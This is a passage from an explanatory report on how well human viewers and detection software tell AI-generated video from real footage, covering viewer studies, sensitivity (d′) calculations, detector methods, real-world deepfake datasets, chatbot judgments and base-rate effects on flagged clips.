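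Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy for video was 57.3% (95% confidence interval 47.8% to 66.6%). This range includes 50%, so viewers may have done no better on average than guessing. Training with feedback, help from AI, and software that exaggerates the faults in a fake raised accuracy to 65.1% across all kinds of media. The group finished searching for papers in October 2024, so most of the videos were probably face manipulations. A review by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's performance.

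### Separating skill from suspicion

Groh's recruited viewers became more suspicious with practice, but no more accurate. Each clip they watched made them about 0.9% more likely to call the next one fake, so by the end they were catching more fakes but also rejecting more real clips. Someone who calls every clip fake will catch every fake without any skill, so the share of fakes caught means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of real clips wrongly called fake.

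Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of fakes caught, and $F$ is the share of real videos mistaken for fakes. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

The formula is based on the idea that every clip seems fake to the viewer to some degree. These impressions form two bell curves, one for real clips and one for fakes, with the curve for fakes higher on the scale. d′ is the distance between the curves. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. A more suspicious viewer has a lower threshold, which raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves d′ unchanged. A viewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell real clips from fakes. If half the clips are fake and the viewer has no bias toward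 either answer, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 gives 84%.

For the recruited viewers in the DFDC test, $H$ is 0.57 and $F$ is about 0.25, so d′ is 0.18 + 0.67 = 0.85. This calculation treats all the viewers as one person and counts undecided answers as mistakes.

### Tests of Sora and its successors

In March 2024, weeks after OpenAI announced Sora, the polling company HarrisX ran the first widely reported test of a text-to-video model. It showed US adults eight clips for the trade magazine Variety. Four were Sora demonstrations, including a drone view of waves at Big Sur and apparent historical footage of the California Gold Rush. HarrisX's *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test* (2024) reports that most people were wrong about five of the eight clips.

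OpenAI had picked those clips, so the survey measured how convincing Sora was at its best. A count of mistakes also combines two errors, accepting a fake and rejecting a real video. A later HarrisX page, *Variety & Open AI*, gives the sample as 1,000 people and reports that 63% misidentified at least five of eight AI-generated videos as real, which contradicts the earlier statement that only half of the clips were Sora's. If 63% did get five or more wrong, respondents did worse than chance, since only about 36% of people guessing at random would make that many mistakes. Results below chance suggest an unusual set of clips, perhaps with real footage that looked artificial and fakes that looked natural.

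Models from 2023 have been tested even less against real footage. Viewers would probably have recognized most ModelScopeT2V clips of people as generated, but researchers mostly asked raters to compare clips from different models. The better experiments used models from 2025 and 2026.

In January 2026 Runway tested whether people could tell video generated by its own model, Gen-4.5, from real video. Runway had an interest in the outcome, but according to its report, *The Turing Reel*, it generated one continuation from the first frame of each stock video and kept every result instead of picking the best. Each of the 1,043 participants watched ten real and ten generated clips, all five seconds long. They classified 57.1% of the clips correctly (58.0% of the real ones and 56.1% of the generated ones), a d′ of only 0.36.

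Runway announced that over 90% of people could not reliably tell generated video from real video. This figure depends on the pass mark, which was 15 out of 20. A person who is right 65% of the time in the long run would reach that mark in about a quarter of attempts, so many people with some ability would have failed. Pure guessing would have produced about 22 passes, but 99 people passed. The average score of 57.1%, slightly better than guessing, is a fairer description of the result.

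Accuracy was between 58% and 65% for faces, hands and human actions, but between 45% and 47% for animals and architecture. The advantage people have with faces thus seems to carry over to generated video, and a forger could avoid it by leaving people out of the video.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, selected their clips, as a forger would. Five designers made several versions of each scene, and the researchers used the best. They showed 18 real and 18 generated clips, all silent, to 87 people, who could replay them as often as they liked. The viewers identified 79% of the image-to-video clips as generated, but only 43% of the text-to-video clips and 49% of the outpainted clips, in which a model extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame. They also wrongly called 36% of the real clips generated, so they distinguished text-to-video clips from real ones poorly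 (d′ = 0.18).

This does not prove that text-to-video is more convincing than image-to-video, because each method used a different model (Google's Veo 3 for text, LTX-Video for still pictures and Alibaba's Wan VACE for outpainting) and only six clips. Sarfraz and colleagues write that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic, but their figures suggest a slight tendency the other way, since people answered "AI-generated" for a little under half of the clips. The exception was real footage of natural scenery, which viewers judged to be AI-generated about 52% of the time.

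### Where viewers look for faults

The benchmarks did not show whether people notice bad physics. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, using 40 people and an eye-tracker. Half of their real clips came from Motamed's physics experiments and half from a stock library, and none contained a recognisable person. They used Veo 3.1 to make a matching version of each scene from a description and one frame. Each person first watched 20 clips normally and described what happened in them, then judged whether each of another 20 was real.

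The viewers were right 66.4% of the time, and 36 of the 40 scored above 50%. They did better on the physics experiments (70.8%) than on the stock footage (62.0%), so collisions, liquids and flames seem to help viewers tell the difference, though the two sets also differed in style. The reported errors imply that viewers correctly identified about 64% of the generated clips and 69% of the real ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.85.

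Viewers' ability to spot generated video depended a lot on whether they were looking for faults. In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on the apparatus turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those trying to spot AI looked more at the sticks. In another clip, a tennis ball changes from green to brown as an orange ball rolls quickly past, and the people who missed the change had mostly been looking elsewhere. People scrolling through a feed are also watching normally, so the 66.4% figure probably overstates what people notice in daily life.

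Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, got a more encouraging result. They showed 36 people a real clip and a synthetic one in turn and asked which was synthetic. The viewers could do this reliably, mainly by sight, and their eyes went to unnatural movement in people and animals more than to odd textures. But choosing between two clips is easier than judging one. The bell-curve model predicts the share of correct choices from d′:

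$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

$\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A viewer with a d′ of 0.85 who gets 66% of single clips right would get 73% of pairs right. Outside a laboratory, viewers aren't given the real clip for comparison.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on everyday scenes. The researchers matched 21 videos generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney with 21 real ones on the same topics, from health, the environment and entertainment. In November 2025, 973 US adults each judged nine generated and nine real clips, without sound. They correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones. The average d′, calculated separately for each person, was 0.66, close to the 0.64 calculated from the pooled rates.

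### Altered faces and generated scenes in one experiment

Comparing studies of altered faces with studies of generated scenes is unreliable because the viewers, clips and rules all differ. Shykula and colleagues solved most of this problem in September 2026 by showing both kinds of fake to the same people. Their collection, DF26, contains 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones, each showing one person speaking. The real clips show people talking to a camera, giving official statements or being interviewed in a studio.

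The group wanted the real and generated clips to differ only in how they were made. It rejected footage that contained writing or a second person, and made every clip five seconds long and 1,280 by 720 pixels. Google's Gemini 2.5 described each real clip from four of its frames, and the group gave the same description to every generator. Three open-weight models each made one version from the text alone and another from the text and the first frame of the real clip. Four commercial models worked from text only. They made no clips of official statements because the platform the group used restricted such clips.

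The viewers were volunteer students, mostly from technical universities. They completed 232 sessions, and the group estimates from the timing that about 118 people took part. Each session had 30 silent clips, five real and five fake from each of three collections. The collections were DF26, Celeb-DF++, whose fakes are all face manipulations, and DeepSpeak v2, which also consists of altered and animated faces. Nobody told the viewers how many clips were fake.

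They recognised real clips equally well in DF26 (76.0%) and Celeb-DF++ (75.5%). But they caught only 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, against 74.5% in Celeb-DF++. The difference in sensitivity is large:

$$d'_{\text{DF26}}=z(0.526)-z(0.240)=0.07+0.71\approx0.8$$

$$d'_{\text{Celeb-DF++}}=z(0.745)-z(0.245)=0.66+0.69=1.35$$

(The paper's counts for individual generators add up to 51.1% caught in DF26, slightly below its main figure, which would make d′ 0.73.)

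The viewers tested by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two rates would have been about the same. Shykula and colleagues therefore go too far in describing 52.6% as barely above chance and in giving their paper the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". A rate of 50% would be chance only for viewers who also called half of the real clips fake. Overall accuracy on DF26 was about 64%, close to what Groh's viewers achieved with face swaps several years earlier.

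One generator reached the point that the subtitle describes. Viewers identified only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model from Lightricks, made from a first frame. They also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they treated the two almost identically (d′ was about 0.04). The detection rate is below the 50% expected from coin flips because viewers tended to call both kinds of clip real, which doesn't mean they found the fakes more convincing. The 25.2% figure comes from only 107 answers, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, and a small visible difference remains possible. Software could still find traces of generation in these clips.

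The other generators varied widely. The last column gives Elo scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that has people vote on which of two generated clips they prefer.

| Model | Text-to-video clips caught | Image-to-video clips caught | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | | 1,221 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | | 1,185 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | | 1,212 |
| Wan 2.2 | 52.1% | 33.6% | 1,106 |
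| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | | 1,213 |
| LTX 2.3 | 45.4% | 25.2% | 1,120 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 42.7% | 46.0% | 1,016 |

Viewers recognized Grok's clips as generated most often, even though Grok had the highest rating. HunyuanVideo had the lowest rating, and its clips were among the harder ones to recognize. People who vote for the better clip may be rewarding sharpness and attractive lighting, which don't necessarily make a clip look like a recording. Clips from free models also passed for real at least as often as those from commercial models, although the commercial models weren't tested on official statements or given a first frame to copy.

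Using a real photograph as the first frame helped two of the three open models considerably. Sarfraz and colleagues found the opposite with an older Lightricks model, and this difference is another reason to doubt that the method explains their result. A photograph of a real person in a real room already contains most of what the viewer sees in a five-second clip of that person talking, so the model only has to move the face and hands.

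The gap between generated and altered video also depends on the type of alteration. In Celeb-DF++, viewers caught 97% of the fakes made with HyperReenact and 94% of those made with LivePortrait, both of which transfer expressions to another face. They caught only 44% of the face swaps made with InSwapper and 42% of those made with HifiFace. Across all eight face-swapping methods, they caught 231 of 394 fakes, or 59%, compared with 83% of the reenactments and talking faces. The swaps alone have a d′ of about 0.9, slightly above DF26's 0.8. A generated speaker is therefore much harder to spot than an average face manipulation but only a little harder than an average face swap, and a good swap can be just as hard.

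| Experiment | Kind of fake | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, recruited viewers | Altered faces, DFDC | 57% | 75% | 0.85 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Altered faces, Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Altered and animated faces, DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Generated speakers, DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
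| Shi and colleagues | Generated physical and stock scenes | 64% | 69% | 0.85 |
| Xue and colleagues | Generated everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.64 |
| Runway | Stock clips continued from a real frame | 56.1% | 58.0% | 0.36 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Text-to-video clips only | 43% | 64% | 0.18 |

None of the results for generated video is zero or above 0.85. But they are averages over easy and hard clips, and a forger needs only one clip that is hard to tell from real video.

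### How well people think they can do

In November 2025, 71% of 1,000 US adults surveyed were at least somewhat confident they could spot AI-generated video, according to Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*. About 34% were fairly confident, 11% were completely confident, and 13% had no confidence.

Such answers are hard to compare with test results, because "somewhat confident" could describe someone who expects to be right 60% of the time. Xue and colleagues instead asked participants before the test what percentage of the clips they would get right. As a group, they expected 61.9% and got 62.5%, so they were not overconfident about their own scores.

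Individual participants badly misjudged how well they would do. The weakest quarter expected to score 59% on average but scored 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and scored 82%. On average, participants ranked themselves at the 63rd percentile of American adults at spotting fakes. So when a witness or a friend is sure that a video is real, their confidence is a poor guide to how well they can spot fakes.

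Participants who used AI tools more often did somewhat better, but they also overestimated their ability by more. Older participants did worse but did not expect to. An earlier study, *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,276 people and found that those who said they already knew a lot about synthetic media were no better at recognising it.

Overconfidence may affect which videos people share. Xue's participants also rated how sure they were about each clip and how likely they were to send it to family or friends. People whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated. They were also slightly more likely to call clips real. These are correlations, and participants gave all three answers together, so one answer could have influenced another.

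The 2026 paper *seeing is not believing* describes an experiment with 100 people in which one group watched clearly labelled AI videos and the other watched real ones. Both groups then watched real videos. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the real ones and less confidence in their judgements. Warning people about fakes can therefore reduce their trust in real videos without making them better at telling the two apart.

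### What a silent five-second clip leaves out

Almost all of these experiments used clips of five to twelve seconds. Longer video allows more time for visible mistakes to appear, but spending longer on a short clip may not help viewers. In the DF26 test, the median time was 6.5 seconds for a correct answer and 8.7 seconds for a wrong one, probably because people took longer over difficult clips, not because thinking harms accuracy.

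Most of the researchers also removed the sound. Cooke and colleagues tested the same 30 videos with and without it, and accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. Even speech in a foreign language helped a little. A model that generates its own soundtrack has to make both the picture and the sound convincing. But Klein and colleagues found that people did worst when they had only the sound, so it may add little when the picture already looks convincing.

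The proportion of fakes in these tests is unrealistic too. About half of the clips were fake, but news footage and family videos usually contain far fewer. Suppose one clip in a hundred is generated and a viewer performs as in the DF26 test, catching 52.6% of the fakes and mistaking 24% of the real clips for fakes. Only about 2% of the clips this viewer calls fake would be fake. In practice, people would probably become less suspicious, but then they would miss more fakes.

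The clips were mostly clean, well-lit stock footage or studio recordings. Phone videos and security footage often look much worse, and poor picture quality hides faults. In Groh's single-clip test, the recruited crowd was right about 29 of the 36 clear clips but only 8 of the 14 that were grainy, blurred or dark. None of these experiments used generated security footage, so the results do not show how often people would mistake it for real.

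Above all, the viewers had no context. They could not ask who filmed a clip, look for another recording of the event or check whether the place existed. Groh and colleagues gave a small indication of how much this matters when they added fake videos of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un speaking. The winning program put the chance that these were fake at 8% and 2% respectively. Most viewers did better than the program, perhaps because they could consider whether either man speaks English or would say such a thing. But outside information can also mislead. After viewers saw the program's verdict on the Kim video, the share of their answers that were right fell from 56% to 34%.

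## Can software detect fully generated video?

Software can measure differences between real and generated clips that are too small for people to see. But for years most video detectors examined only faces. *Detection of GAN-synthesized street videos* (2021) noted that these programs usually crop the frame to the face before analysing it. *Leveraging Pre-Trained Visual Models for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2025) still described video detection as focused largely on faces.

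### What face-swap detectors look for

A face swap puts a generated face into real footage, so the skin inside the border may differ in sharpness, noise or colour from the neck and forehead around it. A detector can learn to find that border. Developers can train such a detector without any deepfakes by blending one person's real face into a photograph of another person and teaching a network to find the border.

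Other detectors examine the face. *Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) lists programs that compare the pose of the head with the positions of the facial features, or look for odd lip movements and skin texture. Some estimate the person's pulse from the video and check whether it varies naturally. The survey *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) describes a detector that relies on the eyes and gaze.

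A fully generated clip has no seam around the face, and no original face showing through at the edges, because one decoder produces the face and its surroundings together. The mouth may still move oddly, but not in the way it does when software redraws lips over existing footage. A program that starts by cutting out a face has nothing to analyse in a clip without people, such as one of an empty warehouse burning.

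### Fingerprints from the decoder

Generated video has its own traces, some of which come from the decoder. The decoder starts with a small latent and enlarges it several times, applying the same learned weights at regular intervals across the picture. This leaves a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels.

To make the pattern visible, Corvi's group first removed the content of the video. They ran each frame $x$ through a noise-removal program $D$ and kept only what the program had taken out:

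$$r=x-D(x)$$

They then applied a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. A repeating pattern appears as a bright spot at the matching frequency. Averaging over 150 videos made the spots stand out:

$$S(u,v)=\operatorname{mean}_{i,\,w}\left|R_i(u,v,w)\right|^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the transform of what remains of video $i$, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the vertical, horizontal and temporal frequencies. The mean is taken over all videos and temporal frequencies. Such spots appeared for all four generators the group illustrated, including one that did not use ordinary diffusion, but not for the real videos. Spots also appeared in the time direction. An examiner with a single suspicious clip can't average over 150 videos, so a detector has to learn to recognise a much weaker signal.

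Compression weakens the fingerprint further. When Corvi's group compressed generated videos in the usual way, most of the spots disappeared from the individual frames and all of them disappeared from the time direction. Compression also added new spots, mostly along the horizontal and vertical axes, to both real and generated video, and a detector could learn those instead. The diagonal spots survived, so the group designed its training around them. They passed real videos through a generator's encoder and decoder to make copies that looked the same but carried the fingerprint. For other fakes, they replaced the low, horizontal and vertical frequencies with those of a matching real video, which left the detector little to use but the diagonals. They trained the detector on only one generator, Pyramid Flow, and improved average accuracy across 15 generators by about 12%.

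A detector can identify a fake by its fingerprint only if it has learned that fingerprint or a similar one. Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Deepfake Images*, tested 11 programs designed to detect generated still pictures. On pictures, their AUROC, the chance that a program scores a random fake above a random real example, was between 89.1% and 99.6%. On frames from four video generators, the best program averaged 69.8%, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspected that compression was the cause, so they retrained eight of the programs on compressed pictures, but this added only about five points. The video generators' fingerprints looked quite different from those of the image generators and from one another. Detectors that the researchers trained on video frames did much better and could learn to detect a new generator's videos from a few examples.

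Cheng, Gui and Wang (2026), in *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification*, look for traces of generation in the smallest differences in brightness. A computer stores each colour value in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, using eight binary digits. The group kept only the last three digits, which give a number from 0 to 7, and rescaled that number to the full range. Real frames then showed fairly regular noise, while generated frames showed clearer and stranger patterns. Their program finds the 16-by-16-pixel patch with the most abrupt changes, enlarges it and passes it to an ordinary video classifier. It beat earlier methods by more than 10% on GenVidBench, a large benchmark.

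### Asking a generator to redraw the clip

Another approach uses one generative model to test for the work of others. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Turns Out I'm Not Real*, describe a detector from Columbia University called DIVID. It adds noise to a frame $x$, has a diffusion model reconstruct the frame from the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original:

$$\text{DIRE}(x)=|x-R(I(x))|$$

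Here $I$ turns the frame into noise and $R$ turns the noise back into a frame. A generated frame should change less than a real one in this process, because it already resembles a diffusion model's output. In the group's example, a real cat's face came back distorted, while a frame from Sora came back almost unchanged. One network then analyses the differences in each frame, and a second combines the results across frames.

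The Columbia group trained DIVID on 1,000 real clips and 1,000 fakes that Stable Video Diffusion had made from frames of those clips. The version that used only reconstruction errors was 93.7% accurate on new clips from the same generator. On unfamiliar generators, its accuracy fell to about 80% for Pika and 61% for Gen-2 and Sora. Adding the original frames raised the average across these three from 67.3% to 71.6%, but a similar network that used only the original frames reached 70.9%. The reconstruction errors therefore helped with the familiar generator but hardly at all with the others.

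A later method, *TRACE* (2026), builds on this idea by using the movement that a flow-matching model predicts along the path from noise to video. This movement is generally smaller for real videos than for generated ones, and it also changes differently along the path. With Open-Sora as the only source of fakes in its training data, the detector averaged an AUROC of 95.1% on closed-source generators in the AIGVDBench benchmark. This is the best evidence so far that some traces are common to many generators.

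### Errors in appearance, motion and geometry

In *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three separate detectors to find errors in the scene itself rather than traces of the decoder. The first received a description of each frame's colours and textures from an existing vision network. The second received only optical flow, or estimated movement. The third received depth maps, which estimate how far away everything is.

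The training set had 6,946 real stock clips and the same number of fakes, which Stable Video Diffusion had made from frames of the real ones. This matching kept the detectors from relying on subject matter, such as learning that clips of mountains are usually real. On new clips from Stable Video Diffusion, detection was 96.8% accurate using appearance, 92.3% using geometry and 86.6% using motion.

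The group also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced each detector. For the appearance detector, these included a man's face that blurred and grass that changed colour around a dog. The motion detector responded to an animal's head that shook unnaturally and to the legs of Sora's wolves as the animals multiplied. The geometry detector responded to a person who was in front of another and then suddenly behind, and to people in a street who changed size.

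These errors carried over to other generators to different degrees. Geometry was the most useful for Sora, at 80%, and appearance for Gen-2, at 77%. Motion fell to 54% for both Pika and Gen-2, little better than guessing, perhaps because each model makes different motion errors. Combining the three detectors gave 81% for Sora, 83% for Pika and 82% for Gen-2. The test sets were small. Sora's had 75 fake and 75 real clips, so the true combined score for Sora could be from about 74% to 87%.

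### Training on a million fakes

If detectors fail on unfamiliar generators, developers can try training them on more generators. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) did this in *DeMamba* with GenVideo, a dataset of more than two million clips. Its training set has about 1.2 million real clips and 1.08 million fakes from ten sources, including Pika, ZeroScope and Stable Video Diffusion. (The paper sometimes gives the number of fakes as 1,048,575, the most rows an Excel sheet can hold below its header, so a spreadsheet may have cut off the list.) The test set has 10,000 real clips and 8,588 fakes from ten other sources, including Gen-2 and Sora.

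The DeMamba detector starts with an existing vision network that turns each frame into a grid of features. It divides the grid into zones and follows each zone through the clip with Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. A small local fault, such as a flickering hand, can then affect the result even if the rest of the clip looks fine. The detector combines the zones with an average of the whole clip to calculate the probability that the clip is fake.

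DeMamba caught 93.9% of the fakes, averaged over the ten test sources. The same vision network without the added component caught 84.4%. DeMamba caught 55 of the 56 Sora clips, but only 65% of those from HotShot, a small open model. Some of the test generators were closely related to those used in training. For example, the training set included clips from ZeroScope, and the test set included clips from ModelScopeT2V, the model ZeroScope was based on.

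Variety in the training data made a large difference. When trained on fakes from a single generator, DeMamba detected 74% to 81% of the test fakes, depending on which generator that was. When trained only on Pika clips, it detected nearly all the clips from a service called MoonValley but only 38% of HotShot's.

### A detector that seemed to generalise

Bohacek and Farid got better results on new generators with a much simpler method. They used seven models to generate 3,100 fake clips of 100 everyday human actions, and matched these with 100 real stock videos. They then used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each frame into 512 numbers describing its content. A standard classifier used these numbers to label each frame real or fake, and each video received the label given to most of its frames.

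This method was 96.9% accurate when all seven models were in the training set. When one model was left out, accuracy on that model's clips was between 91.9% and 96.7%. The researchers report that in the same kind of test, the detector from Vahdati's group fell from an AUROC of at least 98.5% to between 67.1% and 77.3%. Their own method was still 92.3% accurate on video compressed to a tenth of its original data rate. Lowering the resolution had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 93.8% at half the original resolution and 72.8% at a quarter.

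The detector then labelled 97.1% of 100 Sora and Runway clips without people as fake. Every clip in this test was fake, so a program that labelled everything fake would have scored 100%. The next test suggests that the detector did label too many videos fake. On webcam recordings of people talking, it correctly identified 93.1% of the face swaps and lip-syncs but only 15.2% of the genuine videos, for an overall accuracy of about 56%. The researchers were not surprised that it failed on altered faces, since most of each frame was authentic. It probably mislabelled the genuine videos because it had learned what real video looks like from polished stock footage, which webcam recordings don't resemble.

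The table separates results on generators the detectors were trained on from results on unseen ones. The studies used different clips and measures, so results are best compared within each row.

| Detector | Generators in training | Familiar generators | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vahdati and colleagues | Three or four | AUROC 98.5–99.3% | AUROC 67.1–77.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, reconstruction errors only | Stable Video Diffusion | 93.7% correct | 61% on Sora and Gen-2, 80% on Pika |
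| Chang and colleagues | Stable Video Diffusion | 86.6–96.8% correct, each detector alone | 81–83% correct, all three combined |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten sources | | 93.9% of fakes caught |
| Bohacek and Farid | Six or seven | 96.9% correct | 91.9–96.7% correct |
| *TRACE* | Open-Sora | | AUROC 95.1% on closed-source models |

### Fakes from the internet

Researchers made or chose the clips in all of these tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used 45 hours of video that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Much of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists, and from posts on X that other users had disputed. The videos contained speech in 49 languages.

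Seven people labelled the material by tracing clips to their original sources, reading fact-checkers' reports and looking for signs of AI. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the videos, 6.6% of the labels differed, so the group estimated that a good analyst would be at least 90% accurate. The group dropped clips whose status nobody could settle, which probably made the collection easier than what journalists face.

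Three open-source video detectors had AUROCs of 63%, 51% and 50% on the new collection, down from between 87% and 96% on the datasets in their original papers. (The paper's summary gives the drop as 50%, but the figures in its table imply about 41%.) For two of the detectors, accuracy was 21.3% lower on videos that appeared to come from a diffusion model such as Sora than on the others. Training the detectors on part of the new collection reduced the gap to 5.4%, so lack of exposure explained most of it. Videos in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body remained difficult even after retraining.

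The best retrained model was 75% accurate. The group also tested six commercial video detectors, and agreed not to reveal which company's detector got which score. The best of these was 78% accurate, with an AUROC of 79%.

These figures cover a mix of lip-syncs, face swaps and generated clips, but they leave out many of the scenes that text-to-video made possible. The group removed every video without a realistic human face because most of the detectors were designed for faces, so the collection could not include a fake flood or an empty street after an explosion. When a program returned no result for a file, for instance because it found a face in too few frames, the group left that file out of the program's score.

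### Face-swap detectors and generated speakers

DF26, the collection of generated speakers from the viewer tests, is a fairer test of face detectors because every clip shows one person talking. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on the altered faces of FaceForensics++. Most did well on the altered faces in Celeb-DF++, but some did no better than guessing on DF26.

| Detector | AUROC on Celeb-DF++ | AUROC on DF26 |
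|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GenD-CLIP | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| GenD-DINO | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| DFD-HR | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| FSFM | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |
| ForAda | 75.6% | 56.6% |

DFD-FCG, the best detector on altered faces, was useless here. Some scores for individual generators were far below 50%. Effort's AUROC on Grok's clips was 13.6%, which means it usually rated them less likely to be fake than the real videos. Reversing its scores would have given 86.4%, so the program did respond to a difference between real and generated clips, but because of its training on face swaps, it counted that difference as a sign of authenticity.

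Software and people also failed on different clips. Viewers spotted Grok's clips most often, while only one of the nine detectors had an AUROC above 50% on them. Viewers did worst on the clips LTX 2.3 made from a first frame, but three of the detectors separated those from real video fairly well, with scores of about 80% to 84%. Those detectors evidently used traces that people could not see.

To find out how much of the failure came from old training data, Shykula's group retrained GenD-PE, the best of the nine detectors, on image-to-video clips from one new generator at a time. They trained it only on official statements and tested it on casual videos and studio interviews. The mean below covers all ten sets of fakes, including those from the generator used in training.

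| Training fakes | Mean AUROC | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Kling 3.0 | LTX 2.3, from a first frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 76.0% | 66.5% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 86.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 82.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 76.6% | 88.5% | 80.5% | 50.6% | 70.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 72.3% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 78.5% |

Training the detector on HunyuanVideo clips made it much better at detecting Grok and Veo clips, though it had never processed any from either. Training on Wan made almost no difference to the average score, and training on LTX lowered it, even reducing the score for LTX's own image-to-video clips from 86.5% to 78.5%. The small amount of data may be the cause, since the collection has only 71 real official statements, many of them by the same few people. The researchers conclude that old training data caused much of the original failure. The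 HunyuanVideo result supports this, but nobody could have known in advance which generator to train on.

*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) confirms the general result with far more material. Recent open models generated its 20,445 clips from descriptions of 1,363 real videos, 1,000 of them from FaceForensics++. Those 1,000 were also the source videos for the older face swaps, so any change in score probably came from the fakes themselves. Detectors designed for faces lost 13 to 55 points of AUROC, 27 on average, and another 23 on heavily compressed clips. Retraining on the new fakes closed the gap but made the detectors worse at finding the old ones. For most detectors, the features that reveal a swapped face had little in common with those that reveal a generated person. A newsroom that wants to catch both may need two detectors, and must then decide what to do when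 they disagree.

### Asking a chatbot

Most people have no access to these programs, but they can upload a clip to a chatbot and ask whether it is real. In early 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried this with videos from OpenAI's Sora after removing the visible watermark. xAI's Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, OpenAI's ChatGPT 92.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 78% of the time. All three did much better when the watermark was present, so their answers seem to have depended mainly on it.

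Chatbots have done better on easier tasks. Bohacek and Farid cite a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT judged still images of faces with an AUROC of 75%. In the physics tests, Gemini could often pick the generated clip out of a pair, though its accuracy on Sora clips was close to chance. Judging a single unlabelled clip is harder than either task. A chatbot that wrongly says a video is authentic may be worse than no check, because it can give a fluent justification for the wrong answer.

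### What a positive result is worth

When fakes are rare, false alarms are as much of a problem for software as for human viewers. Suppose that 5% of the videos a newsroom receives are generated, and that its detector is right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real clips. Out of 1,000 videos, 50 are fake and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 real ones. The share of flagged clips that are fake is

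$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}=\frac{0.045}{0.14}\approx32\%$$

About two thirds of the flagged clips would be real. A flag is still useful for deciding what to check first, since it raises the probability that a clip is fake from 5% to 32%. A clip that passes is 99.4% likely to be real, but that probability was already 95% before the test. If the detector were right only 78% of the time for both real and fake clips, matching the overall accuracy of the best commercial program in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, 16% of the flagged clips would be fake.

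For example, DeMamba's published scores on Sora imply that it flagged 55 of Sora's 56 clips and about 59 of the 10,000 real ones. A false alarm rate of 0.6% is excellent, but more than half of the flagged clips were real because there were so few fakes.

For 90% of the newsroom's flagged clips to be fake, the detector would need to catch 90% of the fakes with a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. AUROC can't show whether a program achieves this, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, and a user has to choose one. The false alarm rate also depends on the footage. Bohacek and Farid's detector rarely made a mistake on real stock videos but was wrong about most real webcam recordings. Researchers took most of their real clips from stock sites, YouTube and social media, so their results give little idea of how often a detector would wrongly flag security camera footage.

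A forger with access to the same detector could also keep generating versions of a scene until one passed.

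## Why video counts as evidence and what generation changes

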